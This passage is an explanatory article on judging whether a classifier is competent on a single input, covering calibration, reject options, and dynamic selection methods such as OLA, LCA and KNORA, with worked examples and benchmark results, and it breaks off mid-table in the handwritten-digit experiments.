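# Estimating whether a classifier is competent on a single input, and when it should abstain or defer

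## What it means for a classifier to be competent on one input

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "suspicious" or "clear" for a mammogram. Developers train it on labelled examples and then measure its accuracy, the share it classifies correctly of other labelled examples not used in training. Accuracy describes performance across a population of inputs, but someone deciding a single case needs to know whether to rely on one prediction. *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (Shahbazi and Asudeh, 2022) gives the example of a judge deciding on bail for a defendant whom a model predicts to be high risk. The model's accuracy over thousands of past defendants does not settle whether the judge should rely on its prediction for this one.

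The query is the single new input that needs a decision. When there is reason to doubt the classifier's answer, a system has three options. If it has several trained classifiers, it can use a different one. These classifiers form the pool, and each is called a base classifier. The system can also abstain, which means giving no answer (older papers call this rejection). Or it can defer, which means passing the query to a person or another model, either of which can also be wrong. All three options require some estimate of how far to trust a given classifier on the query. Much of the evidence for this estimate comes from a reference set, a collection of labelled examples that developers keep for the purpose. Much of the literature calls it the dynamic selection dataset, or DSEL.

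### The definition

The competence of a classifier on an input is the probability that its answer there is correct. With X for the input, Y for the true label and f for the classifier:

competence of f at x = P( f(x) = Y | X = x )

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) use the word this way in *Metacognitive Selective Ensemble for Mobile Systems*. Other papers use it more loosely. Cruz, Sabourin and colleagues (2018), in *META-DES*, define competence as "how much we trust an expert, given a classification task", and many papers apply the word to whatever score their method computes as a proxy for the probability, such as a count of correct neighbours or a margin of votes.

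A trained classifier normally gives the same answer every time it receives the same input, so the chance in this definition comes from the label, which can differ between identical inputs. If 70% of patients with measurements x have a disease, a classifier that answers "disease" has competence 0.7 at x, and one that answers "healthy" has competence 0.3. If the input determines the label, competence is either 0 or 1. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) work with this simpler case in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* and call the set of inputs on which a model is correct its scope.

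Competence at x depends only on the answer at x, so two classifiers that give the same answer there are equally competent at x, however different their records. There is still reason to trust the classifier with the better record more, but only because we can't observe directly how probable each answer is, and the record is evidence about that.

### Why competence has to be borrowed from other cases

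The true label is unknown at the time of decision. If it arrives later, it shows only whether the classifier was right that one time, and a single correct answer does little to distinguish a competence of 0.51 from one of 0.99. Estimating a probability requires repeated observations, and the same photograph or sensor reading rarely occurs twice.

*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) proves a limit on how precisely the true probability of a label can be estimated from data. Suppose labels are 0 or 1 and inputs vary continuously, so that exact repeats have probability zero. A procedure takes n labelled examples and returns, for a new input, an interval for the probability that the label is 1. The interval must contain the true probability at least 90% of the time, on average over new inputs, whatever the distribution of the data. Barber proved that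 the intervals from any such procedure must also contain the label itself at least 90% of the time. If every label is a fair coin toss, the true probability is 0.5 everywhere, but an interval that contains the label has to reach 0 or 1. Barber's formula puts the average length in this case at no less than 0.9, however large n is. A procedure can achieve that length without looking at any data, by returning the whole range from 0 to 1 nine times in ten and an empty interval the tenth time.

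If no input appears twice, data with coin-toss labels look exactly like data in which every input has a fixed label but the labels are scattered so finely that neighbours disagree. A procedure that must be valid in both cases cannot conclude which one holds. The theorem also applies to competence, because whether the classifier was right is another yes-or-no variable attached to each input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes the same divide for methods that return sets of possible labels. These methods can guarantee validity on average over a population, but they cannot give exact guarantees for a given individual without assumptions about the distribution.

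Estimation methods therefore rely on assumptions. The usual one is smoothness, meaning that similar inputs have similar label probabilities, and Barber notes that nearest-neighbour methods then come with guarantees. Smoothness justifies using a region of competence, the reference examples judged similar to the query, usually its K nearest neighbours. A classifier's local accuracy is the share of that region that it labels correctly. If it labels six of seven neighbours correctly, its estimated competence on the query is 0.86, with a wide margin of error. Tasks with coarse inputs, unlike image tasks, have an alternative to assuming smoothness. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) shows that informative intervals become possible once the number of examples reaches roughly the square root of the effective number of distinct inputs. For a million possible inputs, that is about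 a thousand examples, even though most queries would then be inputs that never occurred in the data.

Borrowing from similar cases also runs into an older difficulty, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) considers the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next twelve months. An insurer looks up the death rate among people like Sam, but he belongs to many groups, and the rate depends on which characteristics define the group. Choosing a distance measure for finding an input's neighbours involves the same kind of choice. Two photographs can be close in colour and far apart in content, so a classifier's local accuracy may be quite different when neighbours are chosen by colour than when they are chosen by content.

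*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) contrasts this route, from group to individual, with the reverse, in which a trained model assigns each individual a probability and group rates follow by averaging. Researchers have tried both routes for estimating competence. The second moves the choice of what counts as similar into the model's training, where it is harder to inspect, but does not obviously eliminate it.

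### Accuracy, confidence, calibration, difficulty, novelty

Average accuracy is the mean of competence over all queries. An accuracy of 90% can mean a competence of 0.9 on every input, or a competence of 1 on nine tenths of the inputs and 0 on the rest. Shahbazi and Asudeh illustrate the difference between accuracy and competence with points in a plane. The data form an elongated cloud, the true label depends on whether a point lies inside a certain circle, and the trained classifier is a straight line with test accuracy above 90%. They consider four queries. The first is surrounded by examples that all share its label, and the classifier is reliable there. The second is surrounded by examples with mixed labels. The other two lie far outside the cloud, and the classifier gets one of them right and one wrong.

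On the far query that the classifier gets right, its competence is 1 by definition, because the label there is fixed. But the answer was lucky, since there were no examples nearby to show which side of the line the query belonged on. Abstaining would give up a correct answer but would still be sensible, because nothing in the data distinguishes this query from the far query that the classifier gets wrong. The examples nearest to that other query all have the label the classifier gave, so checking its accuracy on them would probably not reveal a problem. A correct answer is also lucky when the label is decided by a coin toss, but in that case competence is 0.5, and being right does not raise it.

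**Confidence** is part of the classifier's own output. A neural classifier computes a score for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The largest of these is treated as the probability that the answer is right, but it need not equal that probability. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that ReLU networks, a very common type, almost always give high confidence far from anything in their training data. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear (up to a constant) on each. A straight line leading away from the data eventually crosses its last region boundary, and beyond that point the gap between the top two scores typically grows in proportion to distance. Confidence then rises toward 1 without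 any change in competence. With two classes, a gap of 5 gives a confidence of 0.993, and a gap of 50 gives a number that a computer rounds to 1.

Hein and colleagues changed the training so that confidence drops on inputs far from the training data, and *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gets a similar effect by adding a class whose score dominates on such inputs. Both methods address misleading confidence far from the data, but high confidence closer to the data still doesn't show that the classifier is competent. In 2026, Lee and colleagues still designed their system around the fact that confidence can stay high on wrong answers, particularly when conditions differ from those in training.

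Calibration is the standard attempt to give confidence a meaning. A classifier is calibrated if, among all the queries on which it reports 0.8, it is right on 80%, and likewise for every other score. Calibration is therefore a property of groups of queries. A classifier that is right on 80% of queries and reports 0.8 every time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help identify the 20% it gets wrong. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) makes a related criticism in the debate about risk scores for people, where proponents of calibration infer one person's probability from the frequency among everyone with the same score, without justifying that step. This is the same reference-class problem as in Sam's case, with the score defining the class. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, adds the practical objection that calibration methods that only stretch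 or squeeze the confidence scale leave the order of the queries unchanged. Any wrong answer that ranked above a right one still does, and a system that abstains on the lowest-ranked tenth will abstain on the same queries as before.

Difficulty depends only on the input, while competence depends on both the input and the classifier. If a patient's measurements leave two diagnoses equally probable, no classifier working from those measurements can have a competence above 0.5. In general, competence on an input cannot exceed the probability of its most likely label. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this from a second situation, in which the label is predictable but the chosen type of model cannot express the pattern, as when a straight line has to follow a curved boundary. The two situations may produce similar errors, but they need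 different remedies. Another type of classifier may handle the curved boundary well, but switching classifiers does not help when the two diagnoses are equally probable. Deferral then helps only if the doctor has information that the measurements lack, such as from seeing the patient.

Shahbazi and Asudeh compute their warning score from the data alone, by checking whether the query is an outlier and whether the labels around it disagree. They present its independence from any model as an advantage, and it may be one for auditing a dataset. But the score doesn't measure a classifier's competence, because two classifiers that give different answers on a query get the same score, though at most one of them is right.

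Novelty, the last of these, means that the input is unlike the training data. A novel input can still be easy to classify. Guérin and colleagues took a network that correctly labelled 93.7% of a set of small test photographs and brightened the photographs step by step. Accuracy fell to 80.4% at the first step, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. The images at the first step already differed visibly from the training images, so a monitor that rejected every unfamiliar input would have rejected the 80.4% that the network still labelled correctly. It would also have accepted the network's errors on the original photographs, which were familiar.

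A worse kind of novelty occurs when the true class is not among the classifier's options. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane. Its competence is 0, since no permitted answer is correct, but its confidence may be high if the picture contains some feature that separates cats from dogs. The network's internal features do not reliably reveal such inputs either. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it dogs. A standard distance score, computed on those features, ranked a dog as more unusual than a familiar image about 54% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The training had not required the network to represent what makes a dog different from a cat.

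*Site-specific Deterministic Temperature and Humidity Forecasts with Explainable and Reliable Machine Learning* (2024) recounts a 2019 proposal by Saria and Subbaswamy to check, before trusting a single prediction, that the query is close to the training data and that the model is accurate on the nearest training points. Using both checks is sensible because each detects failures that the other misses. The mixed-label query in the plane is close to plenty of data, so the accuracy check is needed to flag it. The model may well label every neighbour of the far query correctly, in which case only the distance check would flag its wrong answer there.

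### Two lines of research

Dynamic selection means choosing one or more classifiers from the pool for each query. Britto, Sabourin and Oliveira (2014), in their review *Dynamic selection of classifiers*, count a 1993 method by Sabourin and colleagues among the pioneers. For a set of training examples, it stored quantities that carried information about whether each classifier was right, then found the stored example nearest to the query and used the classifier that ranked best there. Woods, Bowyer and Kegelmeyer (1996), in *Combination of Multiple Classifiers Using Local Accuracy Estimates*, replaced these quantities with local accuracy and used only the output of the most locally accurate classifier. This beat other recent ways of combining classifiers on mammogram data, and Woods, Kegelmeyer and Bowyer (1997), in a journal paper of the same title, confirmed the advantage over some rival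 methods on five real data sets. In 2007 and 2008, Ko and colleagues selected a group of classifiers instead of one, using the query's neighbours as "nearest oracles" to identify the classifiers that got those neighbours right. Britto and colleagues found that dynamic selection improved significantly on a single classifier only on some problems, and considered it an open question when it is worth the extra computation. Lee and colleagues (2026) reduced that computation with a system that runs three models out of ten on a stream of motion-sensor data and replaces one when its answers appear unreliable. It achieves about the accuracy of all ten at 2.7 times the speed on a small single-board computer.

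The other line began with machines for reading print. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated the recognition of smudged and deteriorated characters as a problem in decision theory, and one of his criteria was to make as few errors as possible for a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the general relation between the error and rejection rates, and the optimum rejection rule, which is to answer only if the most likely label is probable enough. Current papers usually speak of coverage, the share of queries answered, and selective risk, the error rate on those queries. Chow's rule requires known probabilities. Hellman (1970), in *The Nearest Neighbor Classification Rule with a Reject Option*, gave a rule that needs only labelled examples. It looks at the k nearest examples and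 abstains unless enough of them share a class. This rule was already using neighbours to judge competence 26 years before the first paper by Woods and colleagues. Hendrickx and colleagues describe the modern form as a predictor joined to a rejector. A perfect rejector would compare the prediction with the true relation between inputs and labels, which is unknown.

### Best in the pool, or good enough to act on

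Dynamic selection and classification with a reject option both estimate the same probability. Dynamic selection mostly compares it between classifiers, so relative competence matters. Classification with a reject option compares it with a standard that depends on how serious a mistake would be, so absolute competence matters. Suppose three base classifiers each give a different answer to a query, with competences of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.20. A selector that had these exact numbers would choose the first classifier and would be wrong 65% of the time.

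The procedure of Woods and colleagues, as Britto and colleagues describe it, has no step that could detect this. If all the classifiers in the pool give the same answer, it returns that answer without computing any local accuracies. Otherwise, it computes them and uses the classifier with the highest. This shortcut is sound for selection, because classifiers that give the same answer are equally competent on the query. But their agreement is not evidence that the answer is good, since classifiers that only distinguish cats from dogs can all give the same label to an airplane.

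Some methods do include a standard, though a low one. DES-P, described in *On dynamic ensemble selection and data preprocessing for multi-class imbalance learning* (2018), lets a classifier vote if its local accuracy exceeds that of random guessing, which is 1/L for L classes. With ten classes, a classifier that is right on only one of seven neighbours passes, since 14% is more than 10%. If no classifier passes, the entire pool votes. This is reasonable on a benchmark that requires an answer to every query, because a wrong answer there counts no worse than a missing one, but in a clinic a wrong answer is usually much more harmful than no answer.

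Researchers compare selectors with an imaginary perfect selector, usually called the Oracle, which finds a correct classifier whenever the pool contains one. If every base classifier gets a query wrong, even the Oracle fails, so better competence estimates would not help and the only useful options are to abstain or defer.

The two comparisons also tolerate different errors in the estimates. Suppose the reference examples are somewhat easier than the queries, so that every estimated local accuracy is 0.15 too high. The ranking of the classifiers doesn't change, so selection works as well as before. But a system that answers whenever estimated competence exceeds 0.9 will now accept queries on which its true competence is only about 0.75. It will get about one in four of those wrong, when its designers had allowed for one in ten.

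## Local accuracy: the classifier's record on the nearest labelled examples

The most direct estimate of a classifier's competence on a query is its local accuracy. Woods (1995), in *Computer-aided Diagnosis and Automated Screening of Digital Mammograms*, described the procedure in a report to the US Army, before the conference and journal papers with Bowyer and Kegelmeyer. It has five steps:

1. Run every classifier in the pool on every reference example and store the answers.
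2. When a query arrives, run every classifier on it. If they all give the same answer, return that answer and stop.
3. If they disagree, find the K reference examples nearest to the query.
4. Compute each classifier's local accuracy on those K examples.
5. Return the answer of the classifier with the highest local accuracy.

Woods used the classifiers' own training examples as the reference set. This is risky because a classifier that has memorised its training examples gets nearly all of them right, even if it does badly on new inputs nearby. Britto and colleagues consider a separate validation set better. The classifiers in Woods's pool could use different features of the same input, so the neighbours could differ between classifiers.

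The region of competence is usually the K examples nearest the query. *Dynamic Classifier Selection*, a set of tutorial slides by Cruz, Sabourin and Cavalcanti, describes two alternatives. The first divides the reference set into clusters in advance and computes each classifier's accuracy on each cluster, so a query only needs to be matched to the closest cluster. This is faster, but the results depend heavily on the number of clusters. The second uses the whole reference set and gives less weight to examples farther from the query. This avoids having to choose K but requires more computation.

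### A worked example

This example has two classes, 0 and 1, K = 7 neighbours, and a pool of four classifiers. C always predicts 0 and D always predicts 1. The neighbours are ordered nearest first.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | unknown |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
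| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Overall local accuracy, or OLA, is local accuracy in its plainest form:

OLA = (neighbours the classifier labels correctly) / K

A scores 5/7, B 6/7, C 4/7 and D 3/7, so the procedure chooses B and returns 0.

With seven neighbours, OLA can take only eight values, so ties for first place are likely in a large pool. Woods broke ties by taking the most common answer among the tied classifiers. If that failed, he turned to the classifiers with the next highest score. DESlib, an open-source library of dynamic selection methods, picks the first tied classifier in the list by default, according to DESlib's *Local Class Accuracy (LCA)*.

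If the pool contained only A and D, the procedure would stop at step 2 and return 1, without counting how many neighbours each classifier gets right (five for A and three for D).

Classifier rank uses the same record but counts how many neighbours in a row the classifier labels correctly, starting from the nearest and stopping at the first error. Woods describes it as a better-performing variation on the 1993 method of Sabourin and colleagues. A scores 5, D scores 2, and B and C score 0, so rank chooses A and the system returns 1. B has the best overall record of the four but ties for last because its one error is on the nearest neighbour. A good classifier could also score 0 if the nearest neighbour's label in the reference set is wrong.

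Some later descriptions drop the requirement that the correct answers be consecutive. *Dynamic Classifier Selection*, from the documentation of another library, infodeslib, describes a count of correct answers starting from the closest neighbour. Taken literally, that count equals OLA multiplied by K, and it would choose B.

### An ambiguity in local class accuracy

OLA mixes two records that may differ. A labels two of the neighbours 0 and is right both times, but it labels five of them 1 and is right only three times. On the query A answers 1, so its record when answering 1 is more relevant. Local class accuracy, or LCA, uses only that part of the record. If c is the classifier's answer on the query, then

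LCA = (neighbours it labels c that truly are c) / (neighbours it labels c)

This gives A 3/5, B 4/5, C 4/7 and D 3/7. B still has the highest estimate, though the estimates for A and B are lower than under OLA.

Woods defined LCA as the percentage of the local examples assigned to class c that the classifier labelled correctly. Britto and colleagues describe it the same way in their text, but the algorithm printed beside it takes the nearest examples whose *true* class is c and computes the share that the classifier labels correctly. In a medical test, Woods's version would correspond to the share of people testing positive who are ill, and the algorithm's version to the share of ill people who test positive. A test that always comes out positive gets a perfect score on the second measure, as does a classifier that always gives the same answer.

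If the true-class version uses only the seven neighbours in the example, all four classifiers score 100%, so the score cannot help choose between them. A is right on all three neighbours of class 1, B is right on all four of class 0, and C and D cannot score below 100%.

The confusion extends to software. The formula in DESlib's documentation divides by the number of neighbours that the classifier assigns to c, as Woods did, but the accompanying text describes neighbours that belong to c. The code matched the text, at least in March 2018. An edit from that month, recorded in mledits, a catalogue of code edits, shows that the code kept only neighbours whose true label matched the classifier's answer, both before and after the change. Another library, brew, uses Woods's version. On the example, brew would return 0, while the 2018 DESlib code would produce a four-way tie and, by default, return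 the answer of whichever classifier was listed first. Published LCA results are therefore hard to compare unless the version used is stated.

Only the predicted-class version estimates competence, because the decision depends on how likely the label is to be c when this classifier has answered c for an input in this region. This differs from how often the classifier recognises members of c, which can be high even when its answer of c is uninformative.

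Woods compared OLA and LCA on pixels sampled from 40 mammograms, with six classifiers labelling each pixel as normal or abnormal tissue. LCA did better than OLA, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among neighbourhood sizes from 1 to 50, K = 5 and K = 10 generally worked best. At settings that detected more than 80% of abnormal pixels, LCA had a false alarm rate 0.5 to 2 percentage points below that of the best single classifier. In an image of two to three million pixels, that is 10,000 to 60,000 fewer false alarms. The advantage may be smaller on new images, because Woods picked K = 10 for this comparison after seeing the test results, and pixels from the same mammogram resemble one another.

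### Weighting neighbours by distance

Rank gives priority to near neighbours in an all-or-nothing way. A more gradual method gives each neighbour a weight w equal to 1 divided by its distance from the query. Giacinto and Roli (1999), in *Methods for dynamic classifier selection*, introduced two estimates of this kind, called a priori and a posteriori. Both also use the probabilities that the classifier gives to the labels. A classifier that gives a neighbour's true label a probability of 0.6 earns 0.6 for it in the a priori estimate, where OLA would give it 1 or 0. Writing p(y) for the probability that the classifier gives to label y on a neighbour:

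a priori = (sum of w × p(true label) over all neighbours) / (sum of w over all neighbours)

a posteriori = (sum of w × p(c) over neighbours that truly are c) / (sum of w × p(c) over all neighbours)

The a priori estimate ignores the classifier's answer on the query, as OLA does, but the a posteriori estimate uses it. The denominator of the a posteriori estimate depends on the classifier's answers for the neighbours, as in Woods's LCA.

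Suppose the seven neighbours lie at distances 1 to 7, and the four classifiers give their answers with probability 1. The a priori estimates are then 0.88 for A, 0.67 for D, 0.61 for B and 0.33 for C. B falls from first place to third because the nearest neighbour, which B misclassifies, has 39% of the total weight. The a posteriori estimates are 0.85 for A, 0.67 for D, 0.46 for B and 0.33 for C, so A ranks first under both methods.

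The two methods use a single classifier only if it is clearly ahead. In the algorithm given by Britto and colleagues, the top classifier must lead by a margin of 0.1 over every other classifier that scores at least 0.5. Otherwise, the algorithm picks at random among the classifiers with scores close to the highest. DESlib's *A Priori* instead describes a majority vote of the whole pool in that case. Neither rule ever abstains. The 0.5 threshold only determines which other classifiers the top one is compared with, so if no classifier reaches 0.5, the algorithm still uses the top one's answer.

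Giacinto and Roli (2000) also showed theoretically, in *Dynamic Classifier Selection*, that under some assumptions choosing among imperfect classifiers produces the Bayes classifier, which always gives the most probable label and so makes the fewest errors possible. A classifier's competence on an input cannot exceed the probability of the most likely label, so a selector that knew the exact competences would choose a classifier that gives that label whenever the pool contains such a classifier. However, seven neighbours give only a rough estimate of those competences.

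Modified local accuracy, or MLA, is supposed to be a weighted version of LCA. The formula in DESlib's *Modified Local Accuracy (MLA)* is

MLA = sum of w × p(c) over neighbours that truly are c

MLA involves no division, so its score is not a probability. It also selects neighbours by their true class. With the same distances, A and D both score 1.75, while B and C both score 0.84, so the answer is 1. The constant classifiers again do as well as any classifier that gives the same answer, because no classifier that answers c can score more than the total weight of the neighbours in class c, and one that always answers c with full confidence reaches that maximum. If the pool contains such a classifier for every class, selecting the highest MLA score always gives the class with the most weight among the neighbours, which is the same answer as a weighted vote.

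### Local accuracy minus chance

DES-P, which gives a vote to every classifier that beats random guessing, follows a proposal by Woloszynski, Kurzynski and colleagues (2012), in *A measure of competence based on random classification for dynamic ensemble selection*. As DESlib's *Dynamic Ensemble Selection performance (DES-P)* defines the score for L classes,

DES-P = local accuracy − 1/L

In the example, L is 2 and the scores are 0.21 for A, 0.36 for B, 0.07 for C and −0.07 for D. A, B and C vote, and the answer is 0 by two votes to one. C gets a vote although it ignores its input, because four of the seven neighbours have label 0. The standard has this weakness in general, because the most common label in a region always covers at least 1/L of the neighbours. A classifier that always gives that label will pass unless the labels are evenly split.

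The table collects the results, using the distances from 1 to 7 where a method needs them.

| Estimate | A | B | C | D | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLA | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 (B) |
| LCA, predicted class | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 (B) |
| LCA, true class | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| Rank | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 (A) |
| A priori | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 (A) |
| A posteriori | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 (A) |
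| MLA | 1.75 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.75 | 1 (A or D) |
| DES-P | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0 (A, B, C vote) |

The methods differ mainly in how much more weight they give the nearest neighbours, and the data don't show which weighting is right. The choice also affects abstention. A system that answers only when estimated competence is at least 0.8 would trust B under OLA and A under the a priori estimate, so the two methods would lead it to opposite answers.

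### Why not let the neighbours vote?

If a system has to find the query's labelled neighbours anyway, it could simply return their most common label. This is K-nearest-neighbour (K-NN) classification. In the example, the vote is four to three for 0.

Voting is a special case of OLA. If the pool contained only the constant classifiers C and D, OLA would choose whichever one matched the majority label among the query's neighbours. Here it would choose C, because four neighbours have label 0. Local accuracy can improve on the vote only if the pool contains classifiers that distinguish between inputs within the region.

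Voting assumes that nearby inputs have the same label, while local accuracy assumes that a classifier that is right on nearby inputs will be right on the query. Near the boundary between two classes, the second assumption can hold where the first fails, because a classifier whose dividing line follows the true boundary is right on both sides of it. The slides by Cruz, Sabourin and Cavalcanti show a query with most of its seven neighbours on the other side of the boundary, so a vote gets it wrong. One of the four classifiers shown labels all seven neighbours correctly, so OLA selects it and gets the query right. Another classifier also gets the query right, but its line does not pass through the region, so it gives all seven neighbours the same label and scores only 43%.

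Cruz, Zakane and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Ensemble Selection VS K-NN*, tested whether this matters in practice. They compared 18 dynamic selection methods with K-NN on 30 datasets, repeating each experiment with 20 random splits of the data. A quarter of each dataset trained a pool of 100 perceptrons, which are simple linear classifiers. Half served as the reference set, and the last quarter was for testing. K was 7 throughout. The average accuracies for the methods in this section were:

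| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| DES-P | 82.26% |
| OLA | 79.87% |
| Rank | 79.69% |
| LCA | 79.57% |
| A priori | 78.57% |
| A posteriori | 78.14% |
| 7-nearest-neighbour vote | 77.42% |
| MLA | 77.34% |

OLA beat the vote by about two and a half percentage points, and won on significantly more datasets than would be expected by chance. K-NN had one advantage in the comparison because it could search the training data as well as the reference set. But Cruz and colleagues chose K = 7 because it had worked best for dynamic selection in earlier studies, and K-NN might have done better with another value.

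MLA was the only one of the 18 methods with a lower average than the 7-neighbour vote, and the two were almost equal. The formula suggests that this is because MLA comes close to a weighted vote when many classifiers each predict a single class throughout a region. In a pool of 100 linear classifiers, many will do so, because most regions are small compared with the input space and many dividing lines will not pass through a given one. The a priori and a posteriori methods also did worse than OLA and LCA, so weighting by distance did not help on these datasets, although these methods differ in other ways.

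Moving from OLA to DES-P gained almost as much as moving from voting to OLA. Both methods use the same local accuracies, but OLA relies on the classifier with the best record out of a hundred, while DES-P lets many classifiers vote. With only seven examples, much of the best record may be due to luck. The K-nearest-oracle methods also select groups of classifiers, based on which neighbours each classifier gets right.

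### Hard inputs, and estimating hardness without the label

Cruz and colleagues then asked where the gain came from. They measured the hardness of each test input as the share of its seven nearest neighbours whose label differs from its own:

hardness = (neighbours whose label differs from the query's true label) / K

This part of the study compared K-NN with only the six best selection methods. K-NN was more accurate than all six when hardness was below 0.4. At a hardness of around 0.7, where five of the seven neighbours had a different label, the best selectors were right more than half the time, while K-NN was right about 5% of the time and never right at higher hardness.

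With two classes, k-NN must misclassify any input whose neighbours mostly carry the other label, so its collapse on those inputs was expected. The selectors gained enough on the same inputs to outweigh their losses on the easy ones, which is the informative result. The six selectors included DES-P, which uses the same local accuracies as OLA, but not OLA itself, so how OLA's gain varies with hardness is unknown.

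A system cannot use a query's hardness to decide when to abstain, because the formula requires the query's true label, which is what the system is trying to predict. In the worked example, hardness is 4/7 if the label is 1 and 3/7 if it is 0.

DESlib's *Instance Hardness* uses only the labels of a query's neighbours, and treats the query as hard if the classes overlap in its region. The library can then classify the query by a vote of its neighbours if the hardness is below a threshold, 0.3 by default, and by dynamic selection otherwise. This matches Cruz and colleagues' finding that voting works better on easy inputs and dynamic selection works better on hard ones.

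Farhangian, Ensina and colleagues (2025), in *DRES*, used a different substitute in a system for detecting fake news. Their system can turn an article into numbers in 14 ways, using different language models and word statistics, and an article that is hard to classify in one of these representations may be easy in another. For every training article in every representation, they first compute hardness by the formula above, which is possible because training labels are known. For a new article, the system finds its nearest neighbours in each representation and averages their stored hardness:

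estimated hardness of the query = average stored hardness of its K neighbours

In one illustration, seven neighbours give an average of 0.26. For each query, the system picks the representation with the lowest estimate, which in effect decides the kind of similarity it relies on. It then applies dynamic selection to the ten classifiers trained on that representation. Farhangian and colleagues report notable improvements over earlier methods on three collections of news and political statements.

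DRES always answers, but a system could use the same hardness estimate to abstain when every representation looks hard. Like Shahbazi and Asudeh's warning score, this would measure difficulty, not competence. It would abstain on boundary queries that a well-placed classifier gets right, like the one in the slides. It would also fail to flag the queries on which a vote does worst. If a query's neighbours all have label 0, and so do their own neighbours, the estimated hardness is 0, even if the query's true label is 1 and its actual hardness is therefore 1.

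## The K-nearest-oracle methods

DES-P improved on OLA by letting many classifiers vote instead of relying on one. Britto and colleagues also reported gains in studies that selected a group of classifiers for each query. The K-nearest-oracle methods, or KNORA, are among the best-known ways of choosing the group. Ko's doctoral thesis, *Static and Dynamic Selection of Ensemble of Classifiers* (2007), described them in full, and Ko, Sabourin and Britto presented them in a journal article, *From dynamic classifier selection to dynamic ensemble selection* (2008).

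The idea comes from the perfect selector, which finds a correct classifier whenever the pool contains one. No real system can do this for the query, because it doesn't know the label. But any system can do it for a reference example, whose label is on record. KNORA looks up which classifiers were right on each of the query's K nearest neighbours and lets those classifiers vote. In the seven-neighbour example, they are:

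| Neighbour | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct classifiers | A, D | A, B, D | A, B, C | A, B, D | A, B, C | B, C | B, C |

On the query, A and D answer 1, while B and C answer 0.

### Eliminate, Union and their weighted versions

KNORA-Eliminate, or KNORA-E, looks for classifiers with a perfect local record:

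1. Find the K reference examples nearest to the query.
2. Select every classifier that labels all of them correctly.
3. If there is none, drop the farthest neighbour and repeat step 2.
4. If every classifier is wrong even on the nearest neighbour, apply a fallback rule.
5. Return the majority answer of the selected classifiers.

Ko's description has no step 4, and later authors and programmers have filled the gap in different ways.

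In the example, no classifier is right on all seven neighbours or on the nearest six. Only A is right on the nearest five, so Eliminate selects A and outputs 1.

KNORA-Union, or KNORA-U, accepts imperfect records:

1. Find the K nearest reference examples.
2. Give each classifier one vote for every neighbour it labels correctly.
3. Return the answer with the most votes.

A gets five votes and D gets three, so answer 1 has eight votes. B gets six and C gets four, so answer 0 has ten, and Union outputs 0. DESlib's *k-Nearest Oracle Union (KNORA-U)* describes the same rule.

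Both methods are closely related to scores from the previous section. Under Union, each classifier gets votes equal to its local accuracy multiplied by K, so Union is a vote of the whole pool weighted by OLA. Eliminate is a vote among the classifiers tied for the highest classifier rank, and DESlib's *k-Nearest Oracle-Eliminate (KNORA-E)* computes it that way. There may be only one such classifier in a pool of four, but there are often dozens in a pool of a hundred.

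Ko also proposed a distance-weighted version of each method. The thesis describes each vote's weight only as the distance between neighbour and query, which taken literally would favour distant neighbours. brew uses 1 divided by the distance, as the a priori method does. With the neighbours at distances 1 to 7, weighted Union gives 4.03 votes to the answer 1 and 2.44 to the answer 0, reversing the result of plain Union.

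Weighting can't change Eliminate's results, because the selected classifiers are all right on the same neighbours and so get the same weight. The brew program ignores the weighting setting for Eliminate, with a comment in the code that the weighted version makes no sense. In Ko's experiments, the two versions of Eliminate always had identical scores. Weighting Union sometimes helped on small datasets and sometimes hurt. It raised accuracy from 81.8% to 89.8% in one test on 88 wines, a difference of seven wines, but lowered it from 99.1% to 97.3% in another on 2,100 image segments.

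### The handwritten-digit experiments

Earlier work had found that dynamic selection did no better than static selection, which chooses one group of classifiers in advance and uses it for every query. Ko started from this result, which the 2008 paper repeats in its abstract. Ko suspected that relying on a single classifier was part of the problem, because an overestimate of its competence then goes uncorrected, while a group depends less on any one estimate.

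The main test used handwritten digits from the NIST SD19 collection. Ko trained 100 nearest-neighbour classifiers on 5,000 images, each using only 32 of the 132 available features, chosen at random. The classifiers were deliberately weak so that differences between selection methods would show. Another 10,000 images served as the reference set, and 60,089 as the test set. For static selection, Ko used a genetic algorithm to find a group of classifiers whose majority vote made few errors. The algorithm repeatedly varied and recombined candidate groups, which were checked on a further 10,000 images.

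| Method | Accuracy on test digits |
|---|---|
| One classifier with all 132 features | 93.34% |
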